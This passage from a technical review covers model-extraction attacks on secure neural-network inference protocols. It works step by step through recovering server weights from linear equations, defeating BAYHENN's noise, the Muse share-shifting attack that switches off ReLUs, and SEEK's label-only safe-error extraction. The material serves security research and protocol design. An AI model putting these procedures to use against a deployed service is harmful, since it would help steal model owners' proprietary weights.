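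Convolutional layers need even fewer queries, since the same filter produces an output at every position in the image. In LeNet-5, as Zhang and colleagues configured it, each first-layer filter has 5 × 5 weights and a bias. One 28 × 28 image gives at least 576 equations for these 26 unknowns, so a single sufficiently varied image would reveal the whole layer. For nGraph-HE2, a batch of 4,096 images contains enough input-output pairs for a fully connected layer with up to 4,095 inputs.

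The client can do all of this while following the protocol, so these systems do not meet the definition of semi-honest security for the server. A simulator given only the client's input and output cannot produce 5 and −5, because many networks would return the same final answer with different values at this point.

### Capping the queries

Zhang and colleagues knew about the linear equations and proposed a cap to stop the client from collecting enough of them. They considered a layer with m inputs and m outputs, which has m² weights and m biases. Each training step gives the client m equations. The weights change after every step, but the client computes the gradients itself, so the only additional unknown is the learning rate, which scales the change. The client can therefore solve for all m² + m + 1 unknowns after m + 2 steps.

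The server therefore draws a random limit below m + 2. When a client reaches this limit, the server switches to another client, though it may return to the first later. Zhang and colleagues argued that infinitely many weight matrices would then fit everything the client had seen, so the client could not reconstruct the real matrix.

The argument is correct about the number of solutions, but having many solutions does not keep the individual weights secret. If the toy client stops after the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), infinitely many solutions still fit, but they all have the same biases and the same first column, so the client has learned four of the layer's six parameters. In general, each independent pair removes one degree of freedom from every row of the matrix, and a client one pair short of a full set can write each row in terms of one unknown number.

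The cap is also much harder to apply to inference than to training. While a client waits its turn in training, other clients change the weights in ways it cannot compute, which makes its old equations less useful. In an inference service the weights stay fixed, so a client can combine equations from different days, and the cap has to cover the client's whole lifetime. Two clients, or one client with two accounts, can also pool their pairs.

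A useful cap on queries would also have to be low. The last layer of LeNet-5 has 84 inputs, so 85 suitable queries would reveal it completely. A single query can reveal the first convolutional layer, so any cap that allows queries would leave that layer unprotected.

### Drawing new weights for each query

Xie and colleagues wanted to remove the need for a cap by making the client's equations inaccurate. They used a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed number. In BAYHENN, these distributions are Gaussian, and training determines their means and variances.

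For each query, the server draws several sets of weights from the distributions, four in the digit experiment. It runs the linear layers of all four networks on the encrypted data. At each layer, the client decrypts four sets of activations, applies the non-linear function to each and sends them back encrypted. The client then averages the four final outputs and picks the class with the highest average. The next query uses four new sets of weights, so the client never gets enough equations to solve for any one set.

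The protection reduced accuracy only slightly, from 83.58% for an ordinary network to 83.36% for BAYHENN on a dataset of breast-cancer tissue images. BAYHENN answered in 4.17 seconds, compared with 21.64 for Gazelle. Xie and colleagues trained the randomness into the network because, according to them, adding noise directly to an ordinary network's weights would have reduced accuracy far more.

Xie and colleagues based their security claim for BAYHENN on learning with errors, the problem behind much of lattice cryptography. An attacker sees many linear equations in a set of secret numbers, each with a small random error, and must find the secrets. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible for suitable parameters. Xie and colleagues reasoned that a client trying to solve for BAYHENN's weights faces the same difficulty, and concluded that the server could accept unlimited queries.

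But learning with errors is hard only in modular arithmetic. Suppose that the secret is a whole number s between 0 and 100, and the attacker learns that 1000s is 7003, give or take 3. In ordinary arithmetic, s has to be 7. Modulo 101, however, 1000 wraps around to 91 and 7003 to 34, and the equation has seven solutions spread across most of the range: 7, 17, 27, 37, 47, 57 and 67. BAYHENN's encryption scheme does use a modulus, but the activations have to stay within range, without wrapping around, for the client to compute the non-linear functions correctly. The client therefore sees ordinary numbers with Gaussian noise, which least squares is designed to handle.

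### How Wong and colleagues broke BAYHENN

*Learning Model with Error* (Wong, Ma and colleagues, 2020) refuted BAYHENN's security claim with theoretical analysis and experiments. It defined a security game, a formal test in which an attacker may make certain queries to the system and wins by recovering the model. A semi-honest client can recover all the parameters of a single-layer BAYHENN network. For deeper networks, the attack requires either a malicious client or more queries, and it recovers a complete model "as good as" the Bayesian approximation of the original network.

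Noise of this kind offers so little protection because it averages out. Suppose the toy network's weights and biases are now the means of Gaussian distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The input (0, 0) returns fresh draws of the biases, scattered around 4 and 2. With four draws per query, 25 queries give 100 draws, and their average is typically within 0.01 of the true mean. Another 25 queries with (1, 0) and 25 with (0, 1) determine the mean weights to within about 0.017. The client can also estimate the variances from the spread of the draws, and can then draw new weights and run the Bayesian network itself.

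The same arithmetic is why deeper layers need more queries or a malicious client. An honest client still knows the exact inputs to the second layer, because it computed them. But those inputs vary with the weights drawn for the first layer, so the client cannot repeat one input and average the results. It has to fit a least-squares solution to whatever inputs occur, which may take many more queries if the inputs are nearly linearly dependent. A malicious client can avoid this by encrypting the same convenient vector every time.

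More noise would increase the number of queries needed, but only in proportion to the noise's variance. Noise ten times as large would require a hundred times as many queries for the same precision, and would also make the predictions less reliable. Wong and colleagues concluded that such systems need rigorous security analysis and called on cryptographers and machine-learning researchers to design them together.

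### Hiding the activations again

Boemer, Cammarota and colleagues (2020) warned in *MP2ML* that protocols which reveal activations may be unsuitable for deployment, especially when the model is intellectual property. MP2ML is a hybrid protocol from Intel that keeps nGraph-HE2's encrypted linear layers but replaces its placeholder method for ReLUs, which showed activations to the client, with two-party computation. On the CryptoNets digit network with ReLUs, MP2ML processed 33.3 images per second, compared with 2,959 for nGraph-HE2 on a network of the same type. Hiding the activations therefore reduced throughput by a factor of nearly 90, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

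Because the overhead was that large, showing activations to the client remained attractive, and later designs did so again, this time shuffling the activations first as protection. In MP2ML and the other hybrid protocols, a client that follows the protocol has no input-output pairs to put into the least-squares formula.

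## The Muse attack: shifting secret shares to switch off the ReLUs (2021)

A client that follows a hybrid protocol sees only random-looking shares, so it has no equations to solve for the model's weights. In 2021 Lehmkuhl, Mishra, Srinivasan and Popa showed that a client can obtain such equations by misreporting its shares. If it adds a large enough number before each ReLU and subtracts it afterwards, the ReLU no longer sets negative values to zero, and the network becomes a linear system. The same paper introduced a protocol that resists the attack, and the attack and the protocol are both called Muse.

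In their conference talk, Lehmkuhl and colleagues attribute the attack partly to the number of messages that hybrid protocols exchange. An ordinary prediction service exchanges one pair of messages with the client, while a hybrid protocol has at least one exchange per layer, and each exchange gives the client another share it can change.

### How a negative number gets past a ReLU

Suppose that a hidden activation is −3, the arithmetic is modulo 101, and the server's mask is 40. The client decrypts −3 − 40, which is 58 modulo 101. If it feeds 58 into the joint computation, as the protocol requires, the garbled circuit adds 58 and 40, recognizes 98 as −3, and replaces it with 0. A cheating client does this instead:

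1. It adds 10 to its share and feeds in 68.
2. The circuit adds 68 and 40 and gets 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Since 7 is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged.
3. The circuit hides the 7 behind a fresh mask, say 90, and the client receives 7 − 90, which is 18.
4. The client subtracts the 10 again, encrypts 8 and sends it.
5. The server adds 90 under encryption. It now holds an encryption of 98, so the next layer receives −3.

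The client does not need to know that the activation was −3. A shift of 10 preserves every value from −10 to 40, because the shifted value lies between 0 and 50, the positive half of the range. The client can apply the same shift to every activation in a layer. If it does not know how large the activations are, it can shift by a quarter of the modulus, which for modulus 101 is about 25 and preserves every value from −25 to 25.

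The server cannot detect any of this. The client gets its circuit labels by oblivious transfer, so the server does not learn whether the client asked for the labels of 58 or 68. An encryption of 8 also looks to the server like an encryption of any other number. Chen and Fan say the attack is undetectable because of semantic security, the standard property that a ciphertext reveals nothing about its contents to anyone without the key. The server cannot check the final output for strange results either, because it sends the client its share of the logits and never sees the logits themselves.

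In Delphi, the client collects its circuit labels before it has an input, so it has to choose its shifts in advance. It can do this because the shifts do not depend on the hidden values.

The client can intervene twice at each ReLU, once before it and once after. If the true input is y, and the client adds δ before the ReLU and δ′ after it, the next layer receives

z = ReLU(y + δ) + δ′

The client can choose both numbers freely at every neuron, which gives it three useful settings. Here Δ is larger than any activation in the layer, and v is any number the client chooses.

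| Shift before the ReLU | Shift after the ReLU | Next layer receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(y), as in an honest run |
| +Δ | −Δ | y, so the ReLU is switched off |
| −Δ | v | v, whatever y was |

With the last setting, the client overwrites an activation. If the client chooses v = 0, the neuron contributes nothing to the next layer.

### Additive attacks

The shift is an additive attack, which Daniel Genkin and co-authors studied in 2014 for computations written as circuits of additions and multiplications. The attacker can add a fixed number to any intermediate value but cannot see these values, so the number cannot depend on them. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues define the attack for a single multiplication in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025). When the parties multiply two hidden numbers x and y, the attacker picks an error ε, and the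 result becomes xy + ε. They write that additive attacks apply to nearly all protocols with semi-honest security, and that some of these protocols have no other weakness against a cheating party.

A protocol that limits a cheating client to additive errors does not stop the client from obtaining the weights, as Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues point out in *Don't Eject the Impostor*. In the Muse attack, the client only needs to add constants to hidden numbers, which it can do without seeing them.

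Additive errors reveal the last layer's weights even without the ReLU trick. If the client adds 1 to one input of that layer, each logit changes by the weight connecting it to that input. The client can therefore recover a column of the weight matrix with only two queries, one with the shift and one without. Switching off the ReLUs extends the attack to the rest of the network.

Some protocols compute a ReLU by multiplying y by a secret-shared bit that records whether y is positive. Jagielski and colleagues observe that a cheating party can also flip this bit with an additive error, without knowing its value. The ReLU then keeps negative numbers and sets positive ones to 0, so −3 stays −3 and 5 becomes 0.

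Jagielski and colleagues mainly study training, in which several servers hold shares of the data and jointly compute the model. They show that additive attacks can corrupt a model or leak training data with essentially no risk of detection. This undermines a common argument for semi-honest security, that an established company would not risk getting caught. The argument is even weaker for secure inference. A trained model can be tested for accuracy, but the server in a hybrid protocol never sees the output, and its clients may be anonymous.

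### Recovering the layers from last to first

Switching off the ReLUs does not by itself reveal the weights. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two logits and no biases. Its first weight matrix, W₁, has rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 3), and its second, W₂, has rows (1, −2) and (4, 1). With the ReLUs off, the logits for an input x are W₂W₁x, so two queries are enough to find the product W₂W₁, which has rows (1, −7) and (8.5, −1).

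But infinitely many pairs of matrices have this product. For example, doubling W₁ and halving W₂ leaves it unchanged. The product also isn't a usable copy of the network, because the network has ReLUs between its two layers. For the input (0, 1), the product gives the logits −7 and −1, while the network gives −6 and 3.

The client can separate the layers by overwriting activations, starting at the end of the network. The following procedure needs the same number of queries that Chen and Fan report for the attack.

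1. The client overwrites the two hidden activations with 1 and 0. The last layer receives (1, 0), whatever the input was, and the logits are 1 and 4. These are the first column of W₂.
2. It overwrites them with 0 and 1. The logits are −2 and 1, the second column of W₂.
3. It submits the input (1, 0) with both ReLUs switched off. The logits are 1 and 8.5. Because it now knows W₂, it can solve h₁ − 2h₂ = 1 and 4h₁ + h₂ = 8.5 for the hidden activations. The solution, (2, 0.5), is the first column of W₁.
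4. It submits (0, 1) with the ReLUs off. The logits are −7 and −1, and the solution is (−1, 3), the second column of W₁.

Four queries have revealed all eight weights. An honest client that submitted (0, 1) would have received −6 and 3. Even if it knew W₂, it could only have computed the hidden activations as (0, 3). It could not have found the −1, because the ReLU would have set it to 0.

The client also recovers the weights at their true scale and in their true order, because it set the hidden activations to exactly 1. The extraction is therefore exact, which no black-box attack can achieve.

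The client needs one more input setting per layer to recover the biases. When a linear layer receives only zeros, its output equals its biases. The client reads the last layer's biases directly from the logits and works back to those of earlier layers as in step 3.

In a deeper network, the client recovers the layers from last to first. To recover a layer, it overwrites that layer's input and switches off all later ReLUs, so the layer's output passes through only linear layers to reach the logits. The client must already know those linear layers to work back from the logits. The layers before the target don't affect the result because the client replaces their output. Black-box attacks recover layers in the opposite order.

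### One equation per logit

In the example, the hidden layer has as many neurons as there are logits, so the client could solve for all the hidden activations at once. Hidden layers are usually much wider than the output. Suppose the same network returned only its first logit, which is h₁ − 2h₂. The client would still need one query for each of the two remaining weights in W₂. But for the input (1, 0), it would then learn only that h₁ − 2h₂ = 1, and repeating the query would give the same equation.

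The client can get a different equation by silencing a neuron. With the second neuron silent and the first one's ReLU switched off, the logit is 2, so h₁ = 2. With the first neuron silent instead, the logit is −1, so −2h₂ = −1 and h₂ = 0.5. The input (0, 1) takes another two queries. The client needs six queries in total for six weights.

With c logits, each query gives c equations, and the client can let c neurons through at a time. Consider a layer with n inputs and m outputs, which has nm weights and m biases. The client uses n + 1 input settings, one with all zeros and one for each input set to 1. For each setting, it needs about m/c queries to read all the outputs. The layer therefore takes about (n + 1)m/c queries, which is its number of parameters divided by c. Adding up the layers gives

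number of queries ≈ number of parameters ÷ number of classes

This agrees with Chen and Fan, who list the Muse attack at 1/c queries per parameter and Carlini and colleagues' black-box attack at about 200. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and ten logits, which has 101,770 parameters, the formula gives 10,177 queries. The procedure above takes 10,334 because 128 is not a multiple of ten, so the last group of neurons is incomplete.

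The same rule applies to convolutional layers if each filter weight is counted once, because the client needs to read each filter's output at only one position in the image.

The formula underestimates the number of queries when a network has more classes than its narrowest layer has neurons. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million parameters and, in its ImageNet version, 1,000 classes, so the formula gives 11,700 queries. But its last layer computes the 1,000 logits from only 512 numbers, so a query cannot give more than 512 independent equations about any earlier layer. The attack would therefore need about 22,000 queries, which is still only about one for every 500 parameters.

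### Comparison with the best black-box attack

The Muse attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack according to the paper's abstract, and 24 to 312 times fewer according to the talk slides. The slides compare it with Carlini and colleagues' 2020 attack. The networks in that work have a single output, so by the formula the Muse attack should need one query per parameter. The table divides Carlini and colleagues' query counts by this predicted count, and its last column gives the largest error in any weight they recovered.

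| Network | Parameters | Black-box queries | Ratio to the Muse formula | Largest weight error, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 24 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 312 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 227 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 206 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 92 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

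The ratios run from 24 to 312, which supports the range in the slides. The abstract's figure of 22 would mean about 27,000 queries for the 784-32-1 network, or about 1.09 per parameter, but the difference hardly matters for judging the attack.

Carlini and colleagues list the 10-20-20-1 network with 420 parameters, but the count should be 200 + 400 + 20 = 620, because their other counts include every weight and no biases. With 420 parameters, the ratio would be 334, which is outside both published ranges.

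All of these networks have one output, which is the least favorable case for the Muse attack. With ten logits, it would need about a tenth as many queries. The ratio is lowest for the networks with one hidden layer, where the black-box attack is most efficient. It generally grows with depth, but the 80-40-20-1 network shows that it also depends on the layer sizes.

According to the slides, the attack "perfectly extracts model weights rather than approximating them". Fixed-point encoding makes this plausible. If the server multiplies every weight by 16 and drops the fractional part, all its weights are multiples of 1/16, so a client that computes a weight as 0.49 can conclude that the true value is 0.5. Extraction is exact as long as the accumulated error stays below half a step, or 1/32 here. Rounding affects the Muse attack less than the 2020 black-box attack because the Muse client can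 set an activation to 10 instead of 1, which makes the answer ten times as large while the rounding error stays about the same.

For the networks in the table, exact recovery is a small improvement, because the black-box attack already found every weight to within about 10⁻⁸, far more precisely than a fixed-point service can represent. The greater advantage is that the Muse attack can handle larger networks, though published accounts differ on how much larger. The slides report tests on networks "100x deeper and with 60x the parameters" of those in the 2020 work, which would mean about 6 million parameters if the comparison is with the largest of those networks. Chen and Fan, however, give a maximum depth of ten layers for the Muse attack and four for the 2020 attack, a factor of 2.5.

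They also disagree about how well the attack scales. The slides describe it as scaling with the number of parameters and not with depth, which is correct for the number of queries, as the formula shows. Chen and Fan object that numerical errors accumulate in very deep networks, a problem their own attack avoids by testing one activation at a time. In the Muse attack, information about an early layer passes through every later layer on its way to the logits, and a protocol that rounds after each layer adds a little error each time. Solving the equations can magnify these errors, especially if two neurons in a group have nearly proportional effects on the logits. The client can choose other groups or use larger signals, but the number range limits the signals' size. Ten layers is therefore a safer estimate of the demonstrated depth than several hundred.

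Lehmkuhl and colleagues published the attack as Python scripts, alongside but separate from the Rust and C++ code for the Muse protocol. This suggests that they ran the attack on a simulated service rather than through an existing protocol's encryption. A simulation should give the same query counts, because the attack changes only the numbers the client supplies. It would not show how long the extraction takes, and it could miss rounding errors if it used ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

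### When the attack works

The client needs to know the order and sizes of the network's layers, which it usually learns from the protocol. Gazelle hides the filter sizes, but a client could work them out by setting a single activation to 1 and all the others to 0. The outputs would then be non-zero only where the filter reaches.

The number range must also have room for the shift. Modulo 101, a shift of 10 fails for an activation of −12, because −12 + 10 is still negative. The ReLU returns 0, and the client subtracts the shift and gets −10. The shift also fails for 45, because 55 wraps around to −46 and the ReLU again returns 0. With Gazelle's 20-bit modulus, a shift of a quarter of the range preserves all activations up to about 262,000 in size, in fixed-point units.

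A smaller modulus would be a weak defence, because a range large enough for ordinary images is usually large enough for the attack. Honest inference needs a range that extends from the most negative activation to the most positive. Switching off the ReLUs for the same activations takes about twice that range, but the client can halve its inputs, which halves the activations except for the part that comes from the biases.

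The attack requires an activation function that is linear over part of its input range. The same shift works on leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. ReLU6 also caps its output at 6, so a shift of 3 preserves only activations between −3 and 3, and the client has to keep its signals small. Swish is smooth and almost exactly linear for large positive inputs. A shift of 20 turns −3 into 17, which swish changes by less than a millionth. Chen and Fan list these three functions as suitable targets for their attack, which uses the same kind of shift.

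Many secure protocols replace the sigmoid, which squashes every input into the range from 0 to 1, with a piecewise linear approximation that returns y + 1/2 for inputs y between −1/2 and 1/2. Small activations pass through this middle section without a shift, and the client only has to subtract 1/2 afterwards. Jagielski and colleagues also show that large shifts can force this function to return 0 or 1. To get past max-pooling, the client can raise one number in each window far above the others and subtract the same amount from the result.

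The attack also requires the client to hold shares that it can change during the computation. In fully homomorphic inference the client has none, because the server does the whole computation on encrypted data by itself. In *RobPI*, Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) count resistance to layer-by-layer extraction as one of the main advantages of such systems. A client can still choose its inputs maliciously, and Xue and colleagues attack fully homomorphic services with slightly altered images that cause wrong predictions.

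Finally, the Muse attack needs the logits, though probabilities work nearly as well. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the client loses only one equation per query. If the server returns only a label, the client no longer has a linear system to solve. In step 4 of the example, it would learn only that the second logit was larger than the first, which is true for infinitely many choices of weights. But hiding the logits doesn't prevent the shifts, so the client can still set any activation to any value and see which label the server returns.

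## The SEEK attack: extraction from class labels alone (2022)

When the server returns only a label, the client cannot form the linear equations that the Muse attack solves. Chen and Fan's SEEK (safe-error extraction attack) recovers the parameters from labels alone. The client shifts its shares as in the Muse attack, but it examines one activation at a time and checks only whether a shift changes the label.

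### Finding a tie

The label carries the most information where it is about to change. Let v stand for the client's input together with all its shifts, and F_c(v) for the logit of class c. Then v is a critical point between classes a and b if

F_a(v) = F_b(v) > F_c(v) for every other class c

In other words, two classes tie for the highest logit. The term has another meaning in black-box work. For example, Liu, Ma and colleagues use it for an input at which a neuron switches on or off, and call a tie a decision-boundary point.

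The client finds a tie by bisection. In the toy network of the first section, the input (3, 5) gives the hidden values 5 and −5 before the ReLU and the logits 13 and 11, so the label is the first class. The argmax is a joint computation on shares, so the client can shift the logits too. Adding 10 to the second logit changes the label to the second class. Adding 5 or 2.5 does the same, while adding 1.25 or 1.875 leaves the label at the first class. Each query halves the interval, and after 20 halvings the client knows the tie is at 2 to within about 0.00001.

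Chen and Fan's general version shifts a whole layer. The client draws pairs of random shifts of a fixed size until the two shifts in a pair give different labels, then repeatedly halves the distance between them.

The tie at 2 already shows that the logits differ by 2. A client could measure all the logits this way, up to a common constant, and put the differences into the Muse equations. At 20 bits of precision, this would take roughly 20 queries per parameter, fewer than SEEK needs, but it would have the Muse attack's problem with errors in deep networks. Chen and Fan considered working out the weights from the set of all ties that shifts in a layer can produce, but rejected this because the set becomes too complicated when the layer is far from the output.

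### Errors that do no harm

Their solution comes from attacks on smart cards. An attacker can disturb a card's chip, for example with a voltage spike, while it computes with a secret key, and learn about the key from the faulty result. Some designers therefore had the card check each result and withhold wrong ones. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) showed that key bits can still leak, because the attacker learns whether the card produced a correct answer.

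*The Montgomery Powering Ladder* (Joye and Yen, 2003) gives an example. A card that raises a number to a secret exponent processes the exponent bit by bit. It squares at every bit and multiplies only if the bit is 1, so anyone who measures its power consumption can read the bits. To prevent this, designers made the card multiply at every bit and discard the result if the bit was 0. This protection made another attack possible. An attacker can disturb one of the multiplications, and if the final answer is still correct, the card discarded that result and the bit was 0. A fault that leaves the answer unchanged in this way is called a safe error.

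A ReLU also discards information. It maps both −5 and −2 to 0, so a client that adds 3 to a hidden −5 commits a safe error. The smart-card attacker learns one bit from each fault, but the client can vary the size of its fault to find where the error stops being safe, which reveals the hidden value.

Other extraction attacks on neural networks also use faults. *SNIFF* (2020) describes how to recover exact parameters by injecting faults into the device that runs the network, and Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, applied safe errors to networks on microcontrollers. These attacks require physical access to the hardware, whereas the client in a hybrid protocol can remotely inject a fault of any size at any activation by changing its shares.

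### Measuring a hidden activation

The toy client keeps the input (3, 5) and the shift of 2 on the second logit, so the logits tie at 13. The goal is to measure the two hidden values, which are 5 and −5 but unknown to the client.

The attack first determines the sign by subtracting 1 from a value before the ReLU and making no change after it. If the value is −5, it becomes −6, the ReLU still returns 0, and the tie holds. If the value is 5, it becomes 4, the logits change to 10 and 12, and the tie breaks.

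For a negative value y, the client then adds a growing number η before the ReLU. The ReLU still outputs zero as long as y + η stays below zero. For a positive value, the client subtracts η before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. The two shifts cancel as long as y − η stays above zero.

| Hidden value | Shift before the ReLU | Shift after the ReLU | Next layer receives | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
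| −5 | +3 | 0 | 0, as before | 13 and 13 |
| −5 | +8 | 0 | 3 | 16 and 19 |
| 5 | −3 | +3 | 5, as before | 13 and 13 |
| 5 | −8 | +8 | 8 | 22 and 16 |

In both cases the tie breaks when η passes 5. The client finds this boundary by bisection and attaches the sign it determined earlier.

A single query cannot confirm a tie, because the server returns one of the two classes whether or not their logits are equal. The client therefore makes two queries, adding a small amount ε to the first class's logit in one and to the second class's logit in the other. Each query should return the class whose logit was raised. If the logits have moved apart by more than ε, one of the queries returns the wrong class.

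### From activations to parameters

The client can now read the first layer of the toy network one number at a time. With the input (0, 0), the hidden values equal the biases, 4 and 2. With (1, 0) they are 6 and −2, and subtracting the biases leaves the first column of weights, 2 and −4. With (0, 1) they are 3 and 3, which gives the second column, −1 and 1. The client needs three ties, one for each input, and six measurements for the six parameters. It does not need to know the second layer, whereas the Muse attack has to recover that layer first.

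For a deeper layer, the client overwrites the inputs through the preceding ReLUs, as in the Muse attack. If it sets input i to v and all the others to zero, the weight from input i to output j is

w = (y_j − b_j) / v

where y_j is the measured activation and b_j the bias it measured earlier with all inputs at zero.

### Convolutions, pooling and skip connections

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so SEEK can measure many copies of a number together. If all inputs are zero, every position in an output channel holds the same bias, and the client can shift them all by the same amount. When the shift becomes too large, all the copies change at once, which breaks the tie more clearly.

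To extract the weights, the client makes the input non-zero at regular intervals as wide as the filter. For example, a one-dimensional filter with the weights 2, −1 and 3 and a bias of 4 turns the input 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 into 7, 3, 6, 7, 3, 6, 7, 3, 6. The filter covers exactly one non-zero input at each position, so each output is one weight plus the bias. Subtracting the bias gives three copies of 3, −1 and 2, which are the filter's weights in reverse order.

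This also keeps the number of ties small. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights. Chen and Fan's algorithm needs 65 ties for this layer, one for all the biases and one for each input channel. Each input channel's tie is used for 576 weights.

Max-pooling outputs only the largest number in each window. To measure one of the others, the client subtracts a large number from every activation in the layer except the target, so that the target becomes the largest number in every window that contains it. The windows can overlap, so the target may appear in several outputs, and the client has to shift all of them together when it compensates for a positive value.

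Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an image classifier with skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. The ReLU after the addition receives the sum of two branches, but the client can set one branch's input to zero and measure the other alone. Some skip connections have their own weights, which the client measures in the same way. The client cannot separate the two branches' biases, but only their sum affects the network.

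### What remains unknown in the last layer

No ReLU follows the last linear layer, so the client cannot measure the logits with safe errors and instead uses ties between them directly. In the toy network, setting both hidden activations to zero gives the logits −2 and 6, which tie when the client adds 8 to the first. The client has to add 6 when the hidden activations are (1, 0) and 9 when they are (0, 1). The second class's bias is therefore 8 higher than the first's, and its two weights are 2 lower and 1 higher, respectively.

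The client learns only these differences, so it cannot tell whether the weights are (3, 1) and (1, 2) or (0, 0) and (−2, 1). For a layer with 512 inputs and 1,000 classes, like the last one in ResNet-18, this leaves 513 numbers undetermined out of 513,000. The extraction is therefore exact only up to these constants.

The attacker does not need the missing constants. They add the same amount to every logit, which does not change the softmax output, so the copy computes the same probabilities as the original even though the server never returned any. The SEEK client also recovers the scale of the logits, which cannot be determined from labels alone, because it measures the logits against shifts of known size.

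### The ResNet-18 experiment

Chen and Fan tested the attack on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. SEEK used 45.8 queries per parameter on average, or about half a billion in total. The mean relative error was 4.35 × 10⁻⁵ for weights and 6.68 × 10⁻⁶ for biases. Chen and Fan's abstract gives looser bounds of fewer than 50 queries per parameter and an error below 0.03%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, give the error as about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is about seven times the measured error for weights.

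Chen and Fan tested the attack on a PyTorch model and report no run against a live protocol. It should still work on one, because the shifts stay fixed during each query and the client only has to choose the next set after seeing the label. It is less certain that the errors would be the same, because PyTorch computes in floating point while a hybrid protocol rounds to fixed-point units. With that rounding, the client cannot detect a broken tie until the logits differ by at least one unit. If a change in an activation moves the difference between the logits by only a tenth as much, the measurement can be off by ten units. Larger signals and more copies would reduce this error, but nobody has published the number of queries needed for exact recovery from a rounded network.

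Chen and Fan compare SEEK with earlier attacks in a table, shortened here. Depth is the largest number of layers they judge an attack can handle. Papernot and colleagues, whose attack is in the table, trained substitute models and used each one to generate new inputs close to the boundaries between classes.

| Attack | Server returns | Goal | Depth | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, training | Logits | Functional equivalence | 2 | 0.5 to 5 |
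| Tramèr and colleagues, direct recovery | Labels | Functional equivalence | 1 | 20 to 50 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, training | Labels | Fidelity | 3 | About 100 |
| Papernot and colleagues | Labels | Fidelity | Unlimited | Less than 1 |
| Jagielski and colleagues, training | Labels | Fidelity | Unlimited | Far less than 1 |
| Jagielski and colleagues, direct recovery | Logits | Functional equivalence | 2 | About 10 |
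| Carlini and colleagues | Logits | Functional equivalence | 4 | About 200 |
| Muse | Logits | Exact | 10 | 1 ÷ number of classes |
| SEEK | Labels | Exact | Unlimited | About 50 |

Returning labels instead of logits makes extraction harder. By the estimate in the previous section, the Muse attack would need about 22,000 queries for ResNet-18, so SEEK needs roughly 24,000 times as many.

### Why depth matters so little

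The client can measure an activation in the third layer of ResNet-18 without knowing any weights in other layers. The rest of the network only has to respond when the tie breaks. An error in one weight therefore never affects the calculation of a weight in another layer. This argument is the basis for the "unlimited" depth in the table, and the experiment supports it for a network of 18 layers.

Chen and Fan also point out that a client can attack all the layers at once. Each query in a bisection depends on the label from the previous query, but thousands of bisections can run in parallel across as many machines or accounts as the attacker has.

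Black-box attacks that use only labels still have difficulty with deep networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. Their networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. For each six-layer network, they collected 400,000 points at which the decision boundary bends. Errors accumulated from layer to layer, and some weights could not be recovered from any input because the neuron feeding them was never active when those weights could affect the output.

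The SEEK client avoids the second problem by setting the activation itself. It can also switch any neuron on or off. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can stop a black-box attack, and that observing it switch becomes exponentially harder with depth. A client with access to the shares can switch the neuron in one query by applying a large enough shift.

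SEEK should also tolerate coarse arithmetic better than the polynomial-time black-box attacks, because it does not have to measure tiny changes in slope. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) considers those attacks inapplicable to its own larger convolutional networks, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

The average error of the weights in ResNet-18 did tend to increase towards the output, except in the last layer, because the test for a tie has a tolerance ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the client measures the hidden −5 in the toy network. Once η exceeds 5, each further unit raises one logit by 1 and the other by 2, so the gap between them grows by 1. The test detects the gap when η reaches 5.1, and the client records −5.1. If the weights were 1 and 1.01 instead of 1 and 2, the gap would grow by only 0.01 per unit. The test would not detect it until η reached 15, and the client would record −15.

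According to Chen and Fan, such near-coincidences are rare but more persistent near the output, where activations relate more simply to the logits. In earlier layers, a growing change soon switches other neurons and upsets the balance. The layers' shrinking size may also contribute. A 3 × 3 filter weight appears about 350 times in a 56 × 56 output, as in the first part of ResNet-18, but only four to nine times in the 7 × 7 outputs near the end. Chen and Fan suggest repeating the measurement at different critical points. A tie between two other classes would usually remove the coincidence.

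### Beyond the ReLU

Chen and Fan write that SEEK applies to leaky ReLU "in essentially the same manner", although they tested it only on ReLU. The claim is correct, but the attack needs two changes.

Leaky ReLU passes on changes to negative inputs. With a slope of 0.1 for negative numbers, it turns −5 into −0.5, but adding 3 to the input changes the output to −0.2, which breaks the tie. The client therefore has to subtract a tenth of its shift, here 0.3, from the output, which then stays at −0.5 until η reaches 5, as required. The client also can't force an activation to zero, because a shift of −100 turns −5 into −10.5, which still depends on the hidden value. Instead, it can add v to the unmodified activation and divide the resulting change in the next layer by v to get the weight.

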